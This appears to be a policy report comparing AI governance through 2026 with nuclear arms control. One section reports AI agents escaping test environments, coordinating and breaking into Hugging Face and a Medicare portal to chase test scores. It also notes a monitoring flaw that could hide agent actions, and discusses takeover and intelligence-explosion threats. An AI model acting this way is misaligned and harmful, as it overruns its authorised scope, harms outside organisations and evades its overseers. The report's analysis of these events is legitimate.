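| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force 1 Aug 2024; enforcement powers 2 Aug 2026 | 1.4 / 3.4 | Binding | Commission can demand documents, test models and impose fines | No fine known |
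| Council of Europe convention | Opened 5 Sept 2024 | 1.5 | Binding on states that ratify, once five have | States' own reports | None known |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 26 Aug 2025 | 2.5 | None | None | Meetings planned for Geneva (2026) and New York (2027) |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 Sept 2025; in force 1 Jan 2026 | 2.5 / 2.8 | Binding | Incident reports, whistleblowers, fines | No fine known |
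| Illinois rules on AI in employment | Signed 9 Aug 2024; in force 1 Jan 2026 | 1.4 / 2.8 | Binding on employers | Complaints to a state agency | Not aimed at frontier models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed Dec 2025; in force 1 Jan 2027 | 2.8 / 3.8 | Binding from January 2027 | Incident reports, fines | Not yet in force |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 25 Sept 2026 | 3.5 | Political promise | None | Talks held; no known use of the channel |
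| White House accord | 29 Sept 2026 | 3.5 | None | Auditors that the companies hire | Deadlines set in December |
| US–China understanding on military AI | 19 Nov 2026 | 3.7 | Political promise, as one side describes it | None | None known |

By early December 2026, about as much time had passed since the release of GPT-4 as passed between the Trinity test and April 1949. In April 1949 the United States had a strict domestic law, the talks at the United Nations had failed, and the Soviet Union was less than five months from testing a bomb. More institutions have been created for AI in the same time, and the two leading AI powers are at least talking. But none of these institutions binds both powers and lets each check on the other.

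### Laws that bind companies

The EU's AI Act has the strongest means of enforcement. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them. The makers of the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to change or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

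These rules pass all three tests, but they took longer to arrive than their nuclear equivalent. The US Atomic Energy Act was in force a year and a half after Trinity, while the European Commission gained its powers 3.4 years after GPT-4. The American law was also much stricter, since it gave the government ownership of the dangerous part of the industry. The Commission mostly deals with models already on the market, because the EU AI Act exempts research and testing before release. It has leverage over American companies that want European customers, although a company can keep a model out of Europe.

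The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay matters less for frontier AI, because the rules for general-purpose models are separate.

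California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It also covers a gap in the European rules by requiring companies to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. But the state has no inspectors who can test a model, so it relies on reports from companies and whistleblowers.

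New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. The Illinois rules already in force deal with discrimination by employers and do little about catastrophic risk.

### Changes of course in Washington

President Biden signed an order on AI seven and a half months after GPT-4 appeared. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their models and the results of their safety tests. It was an early example of a binding rule with some means of checking compliance. But it rested on the president's authority alone, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. No president could have cancelled the Atomic Energy Act this way, because Congress had passed it.

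In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute but changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that earlier policy had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Its tasks now also include assessing foreign models and opposing foreign rules that the government considers burdensome to American firms.

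Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave security more weight. It aimed to promote innovation and reduce regulation, but also called for the government to work with companies to protect public and private computer systems (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026).

In September Trump went further, but stopped short of regulation. He signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He issued another executive order the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

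The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee to supervise the team. Trump called the accord morally binding, and in October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

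The task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will implement its controls, which should ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

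These deadlines are an improvement on a general promise because outsiders can check whether companies meet them. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody can fine a company that misses a date. Like the early IAEA, the accord covers only those who volunteer, but the IAEA sent its own inspectors.

### Company promises without a law

Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to set limits on the risks they would accept and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

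Anthropic's safety policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. For the same reason, a promise by one company is a weak institution. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 had the same weakness.

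### Declarations and a convention

International bodies have agreed more on the dangers of AI than on what to do about them. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed, but the declaration required nothing of them. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, at the summit. The institute has skilled staff and has tested many leading models, but it cannot compel a company to hand one over.

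The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding but has weak means of checking compliance. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. It exempts national security. Each government decides how far to apply the convention's principles to private companies and reports on its own progress.

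In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly dialogue among governments, both limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises research, which may help governments agree on facts, as the 1958 Geneva conference of experts did for nuclear testing. But that conference had the narrower and more useful task of working out how to detect a violation.

### The United States and China, from Beijing to Shenzhen

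American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The current talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China gave no date for it, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had published nothing similar.

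The US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was the first held under that arrangement. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in meetings the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel.

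Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results late on the final evening, and China followed the next day. The seventh of the eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is that the two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. They would also set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and puts the next exchange "by" November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

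On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to notify each other of serious incidents, according to Minh Phương (2026) in *Trung Quốc*. He also expected them to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is binding and enforceable, but it is not arms control, because China did not agree to it and threatened countermeasures.

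In Shenzhen, Xi said China and the United States should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. Trump told other Pacific leaders that day that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But in a television interview he said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

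Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start.

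### What is an incident, and who answers?

Neither government has said which events should prompt it to use the channel, or what it would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would qualify, and who would staff each end.

If the definition covers only accidents that a government has confirmed, warnings through the channel may come too late. If it covers every suspicious intrusion, officials may stop paying attention, or each side may use the channel to try to learn about the other's weaknesses.

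Who should answer a hotline call is a harder question than it was in 1963, when the two governments on the line owned the weapons. Private companies run most frontier AI, so an American official who receives a Chinese complaint may first have to ask a company what its software has done. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Such an intrusion is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems before the September summit.

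The military understanding is just as vague. It leaves open which operations are major and whether a commander can approve a whole operation or must confirm each strike, questions raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, so Bessent may have described a shared attitude as if it were a rule. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count missile silos for SALT I, but satellites can't show whether a person or a program approved an attack.

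Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). They could settle some of these questions there, but trade will take up some of their attention. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the planned tariff cuts are unfinished. Because the AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt it.

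Political support for the talks may also be weaker than the summits suggest. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thinks AI safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over American chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". By contrast, the hotline outlasted both Kennedy and Khrushchev because their governments had put its terms in writing and installed the equipment.

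### When did AI's clock start?

GPT-4 is a convenient starting date because governments began to act soon after it appeared, but it is a poor match for Trinity, which proved that a bomb could destroy a city. GPT-4 had no comparable destructive power. It showed that a single model could handle a wide range of intellectual work, which made more dangerous successors easier to imagine. The discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 may be a closer parallel, and the hotline agreement came twenty-four and a half years after that.

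The count could also start when a serious rival appears, as the Soviet Union did with its first bomb test in 1949. For AI, that date could be January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. The agreement on the incident channel came 1.7 years later, whereas the hotline came 13.8 years after the first Soviet test. But American companies had been competing closely with one another well before R1, so AI never had a period of monopoly like the one the United States had in nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949.

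A third candidate is 1 September 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. If the dangerous capability arrived on this date, very little time has passed since. The US–China agreement came 24 days after the rating and the White House accord 28 days after, though neither was simply a response to it, because Beijing and Washington had been discussing AI since May. The EU's enforcement powers began a month before the rating. Counting from the rating, a delay as long as the one between Trinity and the test ban would end in late 2044.

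The rating is OpenAI's own judgement about one kind of danger, and a model that can break into computers is not equivalent to a nuclear weapon. The capability that matters most may not have arrived yet. In that case, governments have begun before the danger arrives, as Niels Bohr wanted them to in 1944.

The right start date depends on the question. GPT-4's release is a reasonable one for measuring how quickly governments react to a new technology. For estimating how much risk builds up while they learn, the lag should be measured from when a system could first cause a catastrophe. By that measure, it may be very short so far, or negative if institutions came before the danger. But early institutions help only if they suit the danger when it comes, and the denaturing plan of 1946 did not. The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention, so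 their rules could fail to cover a dangerous model if developers learn to build one with much less compute.

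## What the AI incidents of 2026 led to

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. If crises lead to better AI governance, these incidents should have changed something. Companies paused some of their work for a few weeks and members of Congress wrote bills, but by early December the United States still had no comprehensive AI law.

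### What happened and what harm it did

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public. Most were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online and began to share what they found. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

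The agents broke in to get a better score on their test, but the break-in did not raise their scores. Most of those involved already had the right answer and acted on the mistaken assumption that the scoring system would also check how they had got it.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Fortune (2026) mentions four other services without naming them. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

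One of the other targets was an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents got into it in June. The company learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Google and Meta later disclosed incidents in which models gained unauthorised internet access, according to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg.

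### Response times

The table counts days from 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

| Response to the Hugging Face intrusion | Date in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses it | 16 July | 3 |
| OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 21 July | 8 |
| Two members of Congress introduce a bill | 23 July | 10 |
| OpenAI announces a training pause | 18 August | 36 |
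| OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 26 August | 44 |
| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 5–11 September | 54–60 |
| The United States and China agree to set up an incident channel | 25 September | 74 |

The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

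Counting from the end of the intrusion makes the response look faster than it was. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with an outage the agents caused on 4 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the system and resumed the tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about seven weeks after the team first noticed the activity. Disclosure of the other incidents took even longer. At least three months passed between the earliest Anthropic incident and its disclosure, and at least ten weeks between the Medicare access and OpenAI's report to the Australian government.

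Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government could not have explained the attack to China that week, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were behind it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev were slow, but both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba.

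The hotline agreement came 235 days after the end of the Cuban missile crisis, compared with 74 days in 2026. The 2026 response was about three times as fast, but the comparison is weak. Washington and Beijing had been discussing AI since May, before the intrusion, and might have agreed on a channel anyway. The hotline's history also shows how Washington and Moscow changed their positions after the crisis, while nothing comparable is public for 2026.

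The events also differed greatly in scale. Kennedy thought war was a real possibility, while in the July incident one company's software broke into another's servers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) evidently treats the real crisis as still to come. It also points out that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, whereas the hotline had a signed memorandum.

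A fairer comparison would use the day each line opened. The hotline opened 306 days after the Cuban crisis ended. To match that, the AI channel would have to open by 15 May 2027. The two governments scheduled their next round of AI talks for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful work, on its latest models intended for release. Other research continued, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this was an easier test than detecting a new incident would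 be.

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, when a research model again gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. They found several ways out, which the company says it closed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

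Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of restraint than an 11-day pause, because OpenAI withheld a finished or nearly finished product from paying customers. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

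OpenAI's training pauses had ended by the beginning of October, and Anthropic had described its pause as temporary from the start. OpenAI can reverse its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra at any time.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a longer-term commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported that a pilot review with this kind of access had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

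Six days at OpenAI was also a short time to study an attack involving hundreds of agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Warning shots, or too little harm?

OpenAI called the July intrusion a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one. A warning shot, in this sense, is a harmful but survivable event that shows a danger clearly enough to change policy. But according to Dnes.bg's summary, an essay in Foreign Affairs argues that the 2026 incidents are unlikely on their own to create the lasting political pressure that a system of controls would need, because they were remote from most people's lives and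 caused no large-scale damage.

The speed of the first bill in Congress supports the warning-shot view. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The July intrusion began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

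The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, grew out of a draft that Roll Call reported on 4 June, five weeks before the intrusion (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was working on a stronger version that would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The incidents may therefore have changed an existing proposal, as the Cuban crisis changed the proposal for a hotline. But Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which could also explain why Trahan wanted a stronger bill.

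In the Senate, a researcher's resignation may have mattered more than the intrusion. In September, negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that, according to people familiar with bipartisan talks, the main motive was the departure from Anthropic of Jacob Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone. The two causes are hard to separate, because a warning about losing control of AI is more believable after agents have broken into another company.

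Voters cared about AI by the midterm elections of 3 November. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First, a group that favours regulation, won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by its main opponent, Leading the Future. These results are a poorer guide to opinion than the polls, because Leading the Future had supported many candidates in safe seats.

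These results do not show that the incidents influenced voters. The 56 percent figure combines AI with data centres, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger over data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centre construction. The Foreign Affairs essay could therefore be right that the incidents alone could not sustain political pressure, even though the pressure was strong in November.

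Data centres may be to AI what fallout was to nuclear testing, a side effect that people notice where they live. The 1963 test ban eased alarm over fallout without stopping weapons development. Local limits on data centres could likewise ease voters' anger while companies build elsewhere and train the same models.

Officials can also conclude from cyberattacks that their country needs to stay ahead in AI, rather than that it should be more cautious. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in such attacks, according to AsiaOne. Kennedy likewise credited American superiority for the outcome in Cuba. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but a government that sees its lead as its main protection has less reason to accept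 limits on its own companies.

It is too early to say that the incidents failed as warning shots. Less than five months have passed since the intrusion, while nearly five years passed between the Castle Bravo test and the moratorium of 1958. Congress also seems to be preparing for the next incident. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to help find the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

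The next Congress will find it hard to pass a strong law. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. President Trump could also veto any bill, as the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

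States may act sooner, although some proposals in Congress would override their laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objects to a federal proposal that would stop states from making such rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

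## Arguments and forecasts: can AI governance wait for crises?

Congress may pass a strong AI law only after an incident worse than those of 2026, much as the hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers and company leaders disagree about whether that would be soon enough. Some expect AI failures to be frequent but survivable, which would let governments write rules as they learn what goes wrong. Others expect AI to become far more capable within a few years and fear that the first serious failure could be permanent.

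### The case for learning from failures

The argument for writing rules after failures has three premises:

1. AI will fail in small, survivable ways before it fails in large ones.
2. Developers can correct software quickly once a failure shows what is wrong with it.
3. Courts, regulators, insurers and security teams can absorb the harm in the meantime.

If all of these are true, governments lose little by waiting, and the rules they eventually write should be better.

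The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that businesses and public bodies take decades to adopt a new technology, even when it improves quickly, so society has time to adjust. They would rather make society resilient to failures than try to control who has the technology. Horowitz and Kahn, who study technology and security, argued in June 2025 for separate rules for each sector. This approach suits a technology with so many uses, because an aviation or medicines regulator already knows what a failure in its field looks like.

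So far, AI's failures have been survivable. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did no large-scale damage, and OpenAI used what it learned to improve its monitoring. Even some people who want to slow AI down think researchers need fairly dangerous models to learn from. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying those models to make later ones safe with experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

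But a small failure is a useful warning only if there is time to act before a much larger one. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, but it illustrates how a fault that is harmless in one model can be disastrous in a more capable successor.

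Quick correction also has limits. A company can shut down a model on its own servers but not a copy running on someone else's. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 22 researchers warn that more capable agents might keep operating outside their developers' systems, in networks that are hard to contain. The developer also has to notice the fault, which took OpenAI weeks.

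Whether ordinary institutions can absorb the harm depends on the kind of harm. In cybersecurity, AI can help defenders about as much as attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that biology is different. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Rules for particular sectors also miss dangers that arise before anyone uses a model in those sectors, such as the July intrusion, which began in a company's internal test.

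The argument for waiting is convincing for most uses of AI, including hiring, lending and medical advice, where a regulator can act after a bad system has harmed some people. It is weak for failures that spread by themselves or that nobody can reverse.

### The case for acting first

Those who want controls in place before a crisis argue that within a few years AI could become able to cause irreversible harm, that governments take longer than that to respond to crises, and that companies will not restrain themselves enough.

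In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The nuclear record only partly supports the comparison, because arms control was slow mainly when at least one government did not want an agreement.

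Competition makes it doubtful that AI companies will restrain themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for research with new DNA technologies, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Private ownership has one advantage over the nuclear case, since a government can pass laws that bind its own companies. But American law could not bind the Soviet bomb programme and cannot bind Chinese AI companies inside China, so this advantage is only partial.

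The claim that irreversible danger is near depends mostly on whether AI will speed up its own development. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, call the extreme case an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. AI systems would do a growing share of AI research and produce better systems, which would do the research even faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that at full automation, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

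More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure the returns to research effort with a number, *r*. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

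The pace of AI software progress depends heavily on whether each doubling in efficiency takes more or less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take a little over two years, which is less time than the superpowers spent negotiating SALT I. If each takes a fifth longer, the same gain takes thirteen years, slightly more than the time between the Trinity test and the IAEA's statute taking effect.

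Other things could still prevent or slow an explosion. Researchers have to test ideas on computers, and nobody knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that AI's contribution has not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though they think it is probably getting close. The evidence makes an explosion plausible enough to plan for, but it is too thin to show that one is likely.

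### What the forecasts imply

The IAEA was founded 12 years after the first nuclear weapons, the test ban came after 18 years, and SALT I came after 27. If governments took as long with AI, counting from the release of GPT-4, they would reach the same stages in 2035, 2041 and 2050. Counting from OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra, the dates would be 2038, 2044 and 2053. If AI becomes dangerous enough for a single failure to be irreversible before those dates, governments will need to act faster than they did with nuclear weapons.

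The best-known early forecasts come from AI Futures, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. At the end of 2025 it moved its date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. Three months later, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), its leader moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

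The group shortened its timelines slightly in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened them much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused some 80 percent of the speed-up. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

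The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, got very different answers for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Condition | Date | Years from GPT-4 |
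|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 4–5 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | None stated | Mid-2028 | 5 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI completes research projects that take people months | Recent trends continue | Mid-2028 | 5 |
| AI Futures, end of 2025 | Superintelligence | None stated | 2034 | 11 |
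| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 27 |

Only the institute's panel forecasts AGI late enough to allow a delay as long as the one before the test ban. Even then, such a delay would not be safe, because the panel's forecasts are medians. An expert whose median is 2050 thinks that if AGI comes this century, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after.

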